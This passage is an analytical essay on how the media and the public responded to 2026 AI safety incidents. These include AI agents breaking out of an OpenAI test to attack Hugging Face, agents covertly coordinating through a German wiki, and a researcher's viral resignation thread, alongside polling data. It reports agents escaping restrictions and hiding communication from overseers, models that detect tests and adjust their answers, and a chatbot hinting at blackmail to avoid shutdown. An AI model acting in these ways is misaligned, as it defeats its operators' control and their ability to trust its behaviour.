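Some evidence suggests that talk about rogue agents did not lead officials to shift the blame away from OpenAI. After months of such talk, Albanese blamed OpenAI for its slowness, and California's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security. The general public may have reacted differently. An experiment could test this by giving people either Patel's version or a dry one and asking who was at fault.

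Glyn Moody raised a similar objection to the word "rogue" in Techdirt, saying that it humanises software in an unhelpful way and is "great for clickbait headlines". Moody still took the risk seriously, and the same article gives a detailed and fairly alarming account of the incidents and of researchers' calls to slow down. Rejecting the vocabulary is a different position from playing down the danger, although people often lump the two together.

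Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, went further and argued that journalists had accepted the industry's story about the power of its products. Higgins wrote that *Time*, a researcher at OpenAI and Representative Ted Lieu, who had posted about "kamikaze agents", were among those who had spread exaggerated versions of the incident. According to Higgins, the agents were poorly restricted and took a logical route to an outside server. Higgins also noted that METR had not examined how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the breach went, which limits what readers can learn from the report about who was to blame.

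But Higgins also wrote that the agents coordinated "as they were instructed to do", which conflicts with the investigation. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they found a way to communicate. "Badly restricted" fairly describes OpenAI's test environment, but it doesn't explain why hundreds of agents used the opening to attack another company. Transformer made the same distinction in August. Only the Hugging Face agents broke out of anything, since people had given the others internet access, by mistake or on purpose. But in every case the models did things their operators did not want.

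In *OpenAI's security fiasco explodes* (2026), Gary Marcus accused the company of understating attacks by calling them "interactions" and of being slow to make each disclosure. Anthropic's report of 9 October was similarly vague about a government website where its model had submitted forms. Two sources told *The New York Times* that the website was the State Department's and that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. "Submitted forms to a website" is accurate, but such bland language from the company responsible can hide what its agents did, just as dramatic language can exaggerate what they are. Bland language is also less likely to be repeated by readers or promoted by a ranking model.

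### Who gains from an alarming account

Milton Mueller made the Internet Governance Project's argument about researchers' incentives in response to the *Wall Street Journal* article on Shambaugh. He compared safety researchers to doctoral students who must find a statistically significant result or waste years of work. He argued that a finding that advanced AI is merely a lot of computing that humans build and manage would never reach the front page. Mueller also saw the article, which carried a large picture of Anthropic's chief executive, as evidence of a public relations campaign by the company.

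The point about incentives is reasonable, and it also applies to the METR team. Cotra's interview was published under the line "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get", which attracts more attention than a verdict of poor network security would. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work, but attention and influence are also rewards. An incentive to find something alarming is a reason to check the finding, but it doesn't show that the finding is wrong.

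Mueller's suspicions about the Shambaugh case were less well founded. Mueller asked whether the code request was part of a laboratory simulation, whether anyone could see the agent's blog and what connected Shambaugh to Anthropic. Shambaugh's first post had already linked to the public code request and the agent's blog, and said that nobody knew who owned the agent. Nothing in the post suggested a laboratory. Mueller had better reason to ask what instructions a human had given, since the operator turned out to be running an experiment of sorts.

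Higgins suspected the companies of profiting from the alarm, because a product that frightens people also impresses them. His suspicion has some support. At a security conference in August, an OpenAI engineering lead called the attack a "watershed moment for computer security", and in July a commentator in Willison's log had asked whether the affair was a very bad marketing stunt. But the disclosure dates are hard to reconcile with this theory. A company that wanted publicity would probably not have kept quiet about the wiki for months, and Google said that its model's break-ins had not warranted public disclosure.

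## A resignation seen 173 million times and the quarrel that followed

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon posted seven messages on X. He was 27 and had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model acquires its basic abilities. In the first message he said he had resigned from Anthropic that day, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. In the third he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that senior staff who sound measured in the press admit their fear in private. He added that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but feel they have to win the race because they trust nobody else to act responsibly. He suggested the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models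 more capable.

The thread is an argument about risk, but people came across it as the story of a man who quit his job. If the complaint about social media is right, interest in the man should have drawn attention away from the argument.

### Half the views came overnight

The first post had 86 million views by the next morning, according to Harding's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*. By the afternoon of 10 September, less than two days after Coxon posted it, Forlini (2026) put the figure at over 150 million. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, gave 169 million on 13 September, and Johnston gave 173 million on the 25th. Half of the views came overnight and almost 90% within two days. Between the 13th and the 25th, the post gained only about 4 million, although journalists were still writing about Coxon.

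Earlier resignation posts drew far fewer views. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which warned that safety had come second to products, drew 6.1 million, Lichtenberg reported. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. Both men had worked on safety, whereas Coxon had done so only in his last week. He wasn't well known on X either, and had never posted there before, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

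But a post about AI can get tens of millions of views without announcing a resignation. In February, an essay on X by the company founder Matt Shumer about AI taking over office work got more than 55 million views in 24 hours, according to *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers* (Kahn, 2026). Coxon's post got over 90 million in its first 24 hours, according to *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, a *Time* interview reprinted by The Bhutanese.

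Geudens (2026), in *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’*, embedded a copy of Coxon's post with its counters. On about 12 September it had 167 million views, 783,000 likes, 162,000 reposts and 19,600 replies, which comes to 5.8 reactions per thousand views:

(783,000 + 162,000 + 19,600) ÷ 167,000 ≈ 5.8

The table compares this with Sharma's post, for which Lichtenberg gave only the number of reposts, and with the September post by the news account First Squawk about OpenAI's models and government websites.

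| Post | Views | Likes per 1,000 views | Reposts per 1,000 views | Replies per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's resignation | 167 million | 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| Sharma's resignation | About 1 million | – | About 5 | – |
| First Squawk on government websites | 37,700 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

Coxon's post had well over a hundred times as many views as Sharma's, but people reposted Sharma's about five times as often per view. Sharma's viewers probably included a larger share of people who already cared about AI safety, while Coxon's post reached millions who normally scroll past the subject. A high reaction rate can therefore mean that the audience was small and keen.

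The figures also give a rough idea of which reactions the ranking model was rewarding. If X's predictions matched these average rates, then under the weights X published in August (0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and about 5 for a reply), likes would have supplied 60% of the post's score from these three reactions, reposts 25% and replies only 15%. So it doesn't look as if X promoted the thread because people were arguing in the replies. However, the calculation omits quotes, private shares and copied links, which have large weights and could change this result.

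Lichtenberg cited "over 100 million accounts on X" as a sign that the public was now open to the idea of an AI apocalypse, but the figure counted views, not accounts. The views outnumbered X's daily mobile users, so repeat showings were probably common. The count also covers only the first post. The prediction about the end of the decade was in the third and the proposed ban was in the sixth, so many people may have seen the accusation without the reasoning or the remedy. Like any view count on a ranked platform, the total doesn't show how much of the reach came from the ranking.

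### Why this resignation and not the others

paddo doubts that the message explains the reach, since other researchers had resigned with much the same one. He credits the people who confirmed it. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Two other Anthropic researchers backed Coxon's account, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also sided mostly with Coxon in a CNN interview on 13 September, as paddo noted.

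The timing is consistent with this explanation, at least in Hubinger's case. Stanciuc (2026) quoted his reply in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* within about eight hours of the thread. Amodei's interview came too late to affect the view count much.

But in July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. By Lichtenberg's account, nothing before Coxon's resignation had a comparable effect. If endorsement by insiders were enough, the letter should have had more effect than one junior researcher. The letter did not centre on one person, however, and "deliberately pacing" is much milder than "gambling with our lives".

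Coxon also had a well-prepared launch. *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that post about AI policy quoted it within 15 minutes. In *AI Safety, Explained*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026), a longtime critic of the movements behind AI safety, saw "what appears to be a coordinated effort" to publicise the resignation. Torres may well be right about the coordination, but paddo replied that this is an ordinary press embargo, which anyone leaving with a message would use, and that Amodei's own essay on pacing AI development had a coordinated launch a few days later. Preparation would help to explain how someone's first post found an audience so quickly, but not why that audience grew to a size that almost no press campaign achieves.

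Lichtenberg offered two further explanations. One is that the public had turned against data centres during 2026, which gave Coxon a more receptive audience than Leike had. The other is an "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for when a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Such a cascade can start almost by accident and can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. paddo and Johnston instead describe a preference cascade, in which people reveal what they already thought once they see others doing so. That fits the AI researchers well, because Hubinger and the others were stating their own beliefs. Among the general public, an availability cascade seems at least as likely, since most people had no settled view about superintelligence to reveal.

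### The wiki report four days earlier

The closest thing to a matched comparison comes from the same week. On Friday 4 September, Von Arx and colleagues (2026) published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, a report on the agents that had taken over a German wiki. Reuters covered it at once, Xinhua published *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) the next day, and *Fortune* published *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) on the Monday. The story was international news before Coxon posted anything.

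The obvious comparison for Coxon's 173 million views is the number of views the researchers' own posts about the wiki received. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces two of those posts, by Sydney Von Arx and Thomas Larsen, but without their view counts. They almost certainly had far fewer views than Coxon's, whose total was large enough to become news itself, but the gap could be a factor of ten or of a thousand. *Fortune*'s reader numbers would also help, because the magazine covered both stories and a comparison within one outlet would remove differences in audience.

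Even with those numbers, the pair would be a poor test of claim 1, that personality stories draw more attention than incidents of comparable importance, because the two items differ too much in importance. The wiki report documented real behaviour that did little damage, while Coxon offered hardly any new evidence but warned that everyone might die. A warning that serious might have drawn more attention than the wiki report even if it had been anonymous.

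The wiki story also came out at a worse time. The researchers published on the Friday before the Labor Day weekend in the United States, and Coxon posted on the Tuesday evening after it. It was the second story that summer about OpenAI's agents using a secret message board. Mowshowitz was furious that OpenAI had not disclosed the incident, but conceded that it showed no capabilities beyond those already known from the Hugging Face attack. The report also needed a technical explanation. The agents were supposed to be able only to read web pages, but they discovered that on some old wikis a request to read a page can be worded so that it changes the page.

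Coxon also benefited from earlier incidents, and some of the attention counted as his was a delayed response to them. Readers had been hearing about escaped agents for seven weeks. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he cited the recent cyber incidents at AI companies as evidence. Amodei's essay, published four days after the thread, opened with the same two worries, AI that improves itself and the Hugging Face attack.

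Reporters kept covering the wiki story after the thread appeared, at least at first, which suggests that the thread didn't push it out of the news. Two days after the thread, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who kept finding more sites where agents had gathered. Journalists also covered the further incidents that OpenAI and Google disclosed the following week. Readers may still have spent less time on those articles than they would have in a quieter week, but a list of headlines can't show that.

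### His shares, his park bench and his argument

Much of the later coverage was about Coxon himself. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* opened with his unvested shares. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reported that he had posted the thread from a park bench in San Francisco, and remarked on how little anyone knew about his education.

Some personal details are useful for judging what he wrote. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before they receive any shares, and Coxon told Axios that he had been there for four. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which gave him a financial interest in the industry, but his accusation could only harm that interest. Critics objected that the phrase "three years at both" companies made a short stay at Anthropic sound long. The length of that stay is unclear. Four months implies that he joined in May, but the Daily Caller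 reported that he joined in July, and some critics put the stay at six weeks. The length matters because he was describing what people at Anthropic admit in private, and a new arrival hears less of that.

The most important detail in Kanchwala's report is that Coxon said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep ahead of its rivals. He was worried that competition would force staff to skip steps in future. His warning was therefore a judgement about the direction of the industry rather than an allegation of particular wrongdoing, which someone who read only the first post could easily have missed.

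Few articles were purely personal. The Free Press Journal profile also explained why Coxon feared systems connected to critical infrastructure, and Kanchwala's piece on the shares included Coxon's account of models that recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their answers. Stanciuc's article, one of the earliest, was almost entirely about Coxon's argument. It stressed that he had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. Forlini complained that Coxon had not told the public what to do. That is fair if "the public" means ordinary readers, since only governments or companies could bring about a ban on improving models.

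His critics argued about the substance too, even when they were rude about the man. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, wrote that Coxon was "huffing the fumes" of his former employers, but also set out to answer his statements directly. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, noted suspiciously that the alarm came just as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, then moved on to the risk itself. Benthall used a standard formula:

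risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

In Coxon's case the exposure is as large as possible, because it includes everyone alive and everyone who might live later. Benthall's objection was that "AI" covers so many different things that nobody can assign a probability to the hazard, and that more ordinary losses are far more likely. This is a debatable but serious argument about AI risk, and Benthall wrote it because the subject was in the news again.

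### Ten thousand posts about the messengers

The backlash shifted attention from Coxon's motives to those of AI safety advocates in general. Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X, and identified dozens of accounts spreading criticism of these advocates. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack and charted how often each appeared. Some posts called the effective altruism movement a "doomer cult". Others tied AI safety to the "woke left", criticised METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, or argued that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine lines of attack were long-standing, and each appeared much more often immediately after Coxon's resignation.

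Many of the busiest accounts had links to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or industry-backed political groups such as Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. Johnston concluded that the accusation of running a funded influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

The data support a weaker conclusion than coordination. Johnston picked the accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so the collection can't show what share of all criticism came from people with industry ties. A sharp rise after 8 September could have come from a campaign, or from people who dislike AI safety all seeing the same widely viewed thread. Johnston himself names heavy posters with no known ties to the industry, and some on the left who dismiss fears about AI as hype. Those who do have links to a company may not be acting on its instructions.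 To show coordination, he would need messages between the accounts, payments, or near-identical wording that appeared before the news could have prompted it.

His categories also mix personal attacks with policy arguments. "Doomer cult" is an attack on people, while the point about liability law is an ordinary policy argument that deserves an answer. He also counted posts without measuring how many people saw them. Users had reposted Coxon's first message 162,000 times by 12 September, about 16 times the number of posts in Johnston's collection.

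Johnston has a side in this dispute because he founded the Midas Project. He acknowledged that many well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI and that they deserve scepticism too. Applying his method to posts attacking the industry, including posts by his own allies, would show whether the two sides behave differently.

### When motives matter

Some critics defend the interest in money and motives on principle. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) traces the history of the rationalist community, a movement devoted to clear thinking where many AI safety advocates started out. It covers what he describes as abusive experiments, race science and a fondness for autocracy, along with the movement's funders and its route into government. Duncan argues that this history matters because the movement's alumni are asking the public to trust them about AI.

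That's a reasonable point when a claim rests on trust. Outsiders can't check Coxon's report that executives are frightened in private, so they have to ask whether he was in a position to know and whether he had a reason to exaggerate. But Von Arx and colleagues put the data behind the wiki report online, so a reader who distrusts the researchers' funders can look at the agents' edits directly. Coxon's motives also mattered less once Hubinger, a senior employee, had confirmed part of the story under his own name. People still had to rely on Hubinger's judgement, though, and his 10% is a personal estimate that can't be checked against data.

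Duncan's argument can't settle whether the warning is true, because neither a movement's ugly history nor a researcher's selflessness shows whether the danger is real.

There is good evidence that the safety side pays for attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that ControlAI, a British nonprofit, had just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science series SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, another AI safety nonprofit, has funded 30 media projects and said it planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of their output in that time dealt with AI's effects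 on society.

Sponsorship gave ControlAI an audience hundreds of times larger than it had found by itself, so the critics are right that some of the alarm online is sponsored. Paid creators didn't always agree with their sponsors, though. Hank Green, the SciShow presenter who made a paid post with ControlAI, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us, and the fellows could meet their quota with videos about jobs. The sums are also small next to the industry's political donations before the midterms, although the Institute's programme is only one of many on the safety side. None of this shows that anyone paid Coxon, whose first post got about 50 times as many views as the two sponsored videos together. The difference in attention is probably smaller, because a view on YouTube may involve far more attention than a view on X.

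The newspaper's most revealing example involves no sponsor. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, described one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot hinted that it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Hardly anyone watched it until he found a more violent detail deep in the research paper and changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder". The video then reached 10 million views. Both versions were about an AI system's behaviour, and neither involved a feud or a famous person. Creators who depend on views may be less tempted to gossip about executives than to choose the most frightening true detail they can find.

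### Two boardroom dramas

The complaint fits an earlier event much better. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The public heard a great deal about who had sided with whom but no clear safety reason, because the board said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. About six months later Helen Toner, who had been on the board, said publicly that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. That was a matter of public interest, but most people who had followed the drama had probably moved on.

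The feeds don't deserve all the blame for this, because reporters and users could hardly pass on an explanation that the directors were keeping to themselves. Leike made the safety complaint publicly in May 2024, and his 6.1 million views suggest it had an audience, though a much smaller one than Coxon's.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, mixed the two subjects differently. Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI, accused it of betraying its original purpose as a nonprofit working for the benefit of humanity. It matters for safety who controls a powerful technology and whether they can abandon a promise to put the public first. But someone could have followed every day of the trial without learning how well OpenAI was containing its agents, because a court hearing that dispute has to examine what the founders promised and why they fell out, and has little reason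 to ask about containment.

Unlike Altman and Musk, Coxon described the danger in his first post. Anyone who repeated the story of his resignation also repeated his accusation, and even the articles about his shares had to explain why he left, so his story probably drew far more attention to the risk than it took away. But that attention went mainly to one kind of risk. People who saw only the first post learned that a researcher feared a future superintelligence, but not that agents already in use had broken into companies, or that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

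## What the public knows and believes: polls and message tests

Coxon's first post got 173 million views, but that doesn't show what anyone learned from it. Claim 3 is that an imbalance in attention changes what people know or do. Surveys can measure four things that bear on this claim, and people who quote polls often treat one of them as evidence of another. The questions in this table are invented.

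| What it measures | Example |
|---|---|
| Awareness | Have you heard about AI agents breaking into a company's systems in July? |
| Factual knowledge | Which company was testing those agents? |
| Opinion | Should the law require AI companies to report such incidents? |
| Salience | Which issue matters most to your vote? |

A voter can have firm answers to the last two questions without having heard of the attack. If personality stories crowd out coverage of incidents, the effect should appear first in awareness and knowledge, but pollsters mostly ask about opinion.

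### What people knew before July 2026

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of American adults, one of 1,330 people from 17 February to 20 March and one of 1,320 from 16 June to 19 July. The second ended two days before OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so together they make a good baseline. In the summer survey, 76% said they had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI, about the same as the 78% in the spring, and only 5% had heard nothing. These figures measure awareness of AI in general, and people can hear a great deal about AI from colleagues who use it to write emails without ever hearing of an incident.

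From 13 to 20 March, the polling firm YouGov showed 2,187 registered voters a list of companies and asked which they had heard of. In *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) report that 96% had heard of Google, 74% of OpenAI, 54% of Nvidia, 47% of Anthropic and 15% of xAI. Only 1.8% ticked Moros, an invented company on the list, so random ticking was rare.

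These figures count against the complaint. When OpenAI and Anthropic quarrelled in March, more than half of voters had never heard of one of the two companies. Gossip about that company can hardly have occupied those voters, although they may have known of Elon Musk or Sam Altman without knowing which companies they worked for.

The best evidence on factual knowledge is an older survey of 2,519 American adults, conducted from 7 to 16 October 2025 and reported in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026). About 42% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", 33% disagreed and the rest did neither. By contrast, 74% knew that an AI system could be wrong even when it gave a definitive answer, and 53% had personally seen one give a wrong answer that sounded real.

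So people understood the failure they had experienced themselves better than the one they would have had to read about. That fits the idea that news of misbehaving systems was not reaching them, but the statement is ambiguous. Someone might agree with it because a chatbot waits for a prompt, and still accept that an agent can do things its user never asked for. The researchers had also told everyone at the start that some AI can work "without human supervision", which may have discouraged people from agreeing.

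The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted from 29 May to 3 June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. The share who thought extinction likely but did not list AI was 25%.

The overlap is the interesting part. If 27% thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without listing AI, only about 2% did both:

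- Among voters who thought extinction likely, about 2 in 27, or 7%, put AI in their top two.
- Among all other voters, about 4 in 73, or 5%, did so.

Both figures are rounded, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made almost no difference to whether people treated AI as a voting issue. A voter who lists rent and healthcare may also care about many other issues, so "don't care" is too harsh a description. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thought the danger would stay theoretical to people until they saw its effects in their own lives. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would change that. This was about a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

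### Who had heard of the attack

The most direct test of claim 3 is to ask people whether they had heard of the Hugging Face attack, and one set of focus groups gives a rough answer. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script to show which passages they like. The August script told the story of the attack. Most participants had not heard it before, and many were horrified.

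By then OpenAI's admission was more than three weeks old and had made headlines around the world. Evidently a story can get heavy press coverage without most people hearing of it, so counts of articles make the public look better informed than it is. The second burst of coverage, after METR's investigation, began six days after the last session, so awareness may have been higher by September.

But these were small discussion groups, not a random sample of the country, and the summary doesn't give the number of participants or the share counted as "most". The findings also aren't evidence that gossip was to blame. Participants may have heard nothing about feuds between AI executives either, in which case they were just not following AI.

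To measure awareness properly, pollsters should ask the same people about several events, including an invented one, as Alvarez's team did with companies. Suppose 30% say they have heard of the attack, 45% of Coxon's resignation and 5% of an incident that never happened. The gap between the attack and the resignation could not come from people who claim to have heard of everything. Pollsters should describe the events as well as name them, because someone may remember that an AI got out of its test but not the odd name "Hugging Face". They should then ask who was responsible, since someone who has heard of a rogue AI but thinks it came from China is aware of the event without knowing much about it.

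Even a large gap would be hard to interpret, because people who had heard of Coxon but not of the attack would still have received a warning about AI.

### Opinions after the summer

Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026). They wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. One would expect this kind of worry after a summer of escaped agents and Coxon's thread.

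The incidents of the summer may have confirmed a fear that most people already had. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polls from 2023 to 2025 in which about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, with little change over time. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* reports an online survey of 8,559 Americans from 22 to 25 January 2026, in which 69% expected AI to be mostly harmful if it became more intelligent than humans.

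The polls don't establish a trend in how many people think AI is advancing too fast. In that January survey, 57% thought so. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported about half in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported 64% in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Differences between the polls are a likelier explanation for the changing figures than alarm falling over a summer of break-ins and then rising sharply. Registered voters are not the same group as all Americans, and pollsters recruit people and word their questions differently.

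A change in wording alone can shift poll results more than most events do. When Blue Rose Research asked about AI's "long-term impact" on society as a whole, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. When it asked about AI's "future development", 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) avoids part of this problem by repeating the same question each year. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. These figures can't show whether the incidents caused the rise, because polls a year apart can't establish whether opinion changed before or after July, and the share had already been 40% in 2023. The share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 73% to 79%, so worry about work could explain the rise in negative views at least as well as worry about rogue agents could.

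In the same survey, 70% of people called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI. That figure measures confidence, so the Wisconsin survey, which asked about particular facts, is a better guide to what people know.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center has the strongest evidence on change, because 1,241 people answered both its surveys. When researchers interview the same people twice, an apparent shift can't come from having happened to recruit gloomier people the second time. Here are the changes between the two surveys, with 95% confidence intervals, in percentage points:

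| Opinion | Spring | Summer | Change, comparing the full samples | Change, among people interviewed twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% | +11.8 (6.9 to 16.6) | +12.5 (9.0 to 16.1) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | +2.5 (−2.1 to 7.2) | +3.4 (−0.3 to 7.1) |
| AI's effect on the US will be negative | 42% | 39% | −2.4 (−7.2 to 2.4) | −1.4 (−5.1 to 2.3) |

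Only the change in views on data centres was clearly more than chance. It was large and took four months, and nearly all of it must have happened before anyone knew about the Hugging Face attack. Anyone who compared a poll from March with one from September might have wrongly attributed the shift to the attack or the resignation. The people whose views hardened also did not report hearing more about AI in general, as the share who had heard "a great deal" was 27% in spring and 23% in summer.

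The regulation figures suggest that the attack could not have changed opinion much, because more than two-thirds of adults already thought the government had done too little. Engagious likewise found that participants in its first round supported six safety policies, including mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. If people back the rules anyway, not knowing about an incident does little to reduce their support, though it might affect how much they care whether politicians pass the rules.

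### Did the resignation make AI a bigger issue?

Blue Rose Research, Democratic pollster David Shor's firm, has done much to spread the idea that AI is becoming a voting issue. In its slides from early 2026, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues, but its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* said the polling showed that AI mattered more to voters than guns, climate change or abortion.

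The firm reportedly saw another jump in the week after Coxon resigned. That report is weak evidence without the question and the figures behind it, and even a carefully measured jump would be hard to attribute to the resignation, because a poll taken before and after that week measures the combined effect of everything that happened in it. On the same Tuesday, SiliconANGLE reported, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had solved a famous open problem about the equations that describe how fluids move. The wiki story was four days old, Amodei's essay came out that weekend, and a week after the thread Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both attended a conference in Washington on AI's dangers. Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, wrote that the conference followed a week of "dire warnings" and "alarming disclosures" about safety incidents.

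The jump, if there was one, left AI far from the top of voters' concerns. Gold's September poll asked voters which of 13 issues they cared about, and AI came last. The client was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician who had campaigned for AI regulation and lost a race for Congress after the industry spent millions against him. The result is more believable because the client would presumably have wanted AI to rank higher. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites two more results from October. When *The New York Times* and Siena asked voters to name, in their own words, the most important issue for their vote, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres. When Reuters and Ipsos asked about the most important problem facing the country, 3% chose AI.

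| Poll | When | What people chose | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research | Early 2026 | Importance of 39 issues | 29th, with the fastest rise |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June | Top two issues | 6% |
| Poll for Bores's group, in Gold | September | Issues they cared about, from 13 | Last |
| *Times*/Siena, in Hashim and colleagues | October | Most important issue for their vote, in their own words | Under 0.5% |
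| Reuters/Ipsos, in Hashim and colleagues | October | Most important problem facing the US | 3% |

These results don't show that salience fell between June and October. People mention minor issues more often when they can choose two issues instead of one, and a list reminds them of issues they would not have thought of.

The results also conflict less with Blue Rose's ranking than they seem to, because an issue that mildly worries everybody does well in an average ranking but badly when a pollster asks only for the most important issue. Suppose 100 voters all rank AI 10th, while 5 of them rank abortion 1st and the other 95 rank it 30th. AI's average rank is 10 and abortion's is about 29, so AI looks far more important. But if a pollster asks only for the top issue, abortion gets 5% and AI gets 0%.

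Hashim and colleagues point out that even in the *Times*/Siena poll of battleground states, AI ranked above crime, gun policies and racism. That is less impressive than it sounds, because AI got less than 1%, and a few dozen voters can reorder the bottom of such a list. They argue more convincingly that intensity matters, since guns and abortion have never been top-five issues for most voters, yet small blocs who vote only on those issues can swing elections.

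In *Polling as Propaganda*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank friendly to the technology industry, attacked Blue Rose's spring report. It objected that the final slide shows which AI messages win support for Democrats, and that many questions steer people towards an answer. Its best example is a choice between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI and letting technology companies "profit while eliminating jobs in the US". Few people would choose the second, whatever they think about AI policy. ITIF also complained that the report gave more prominence to the 69% who feared superintelligent AI than to the almost even split between optimists and pessimists.

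Those are good reasons to distrust the questions on jobs and profits. They are weaker reasons to distrust the question on AI's pace, whose answer options were "too fast", "right pace", "too slowly" and "not sure". A steady bias also would not create a rise over time if the firm asked the same question of the same kind of people. ITIF was writing about the spring report, so none of this settles whether the September jump was real.

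It is also hard to find an effect of the July attack on salience. In the table, the Blue Rose Research and The Argument results date from before the attack and the other three from after it, but the questions differed. A monthly poll with fixed wording would be better, though small percentages would still be hard to track. With 1,500 people in each poll, the margin of error on a rise from 2% to 3% is at least 1.1 points, so pollsters could not be sure that anything had changed even if the share of people naming AI had grown by half.

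### Testing messages

A before-and-after poll mixes the effect of an event with the effect of everything else in the news. In a randomised test, researchers randomly assign people to see different messages. The groups live through the same news, so a difference between them that is too large to be chance must come from the message. But participants read the message because researchers show it to them, so a message can work well in a test and reach nobody in real life.

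Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparable. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. In simplified form, the score is:

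score = share who picked the message as most compelling − share who picked it as least compelling

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth of the six among 18- to 24-year-olds. The researchers concluded that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

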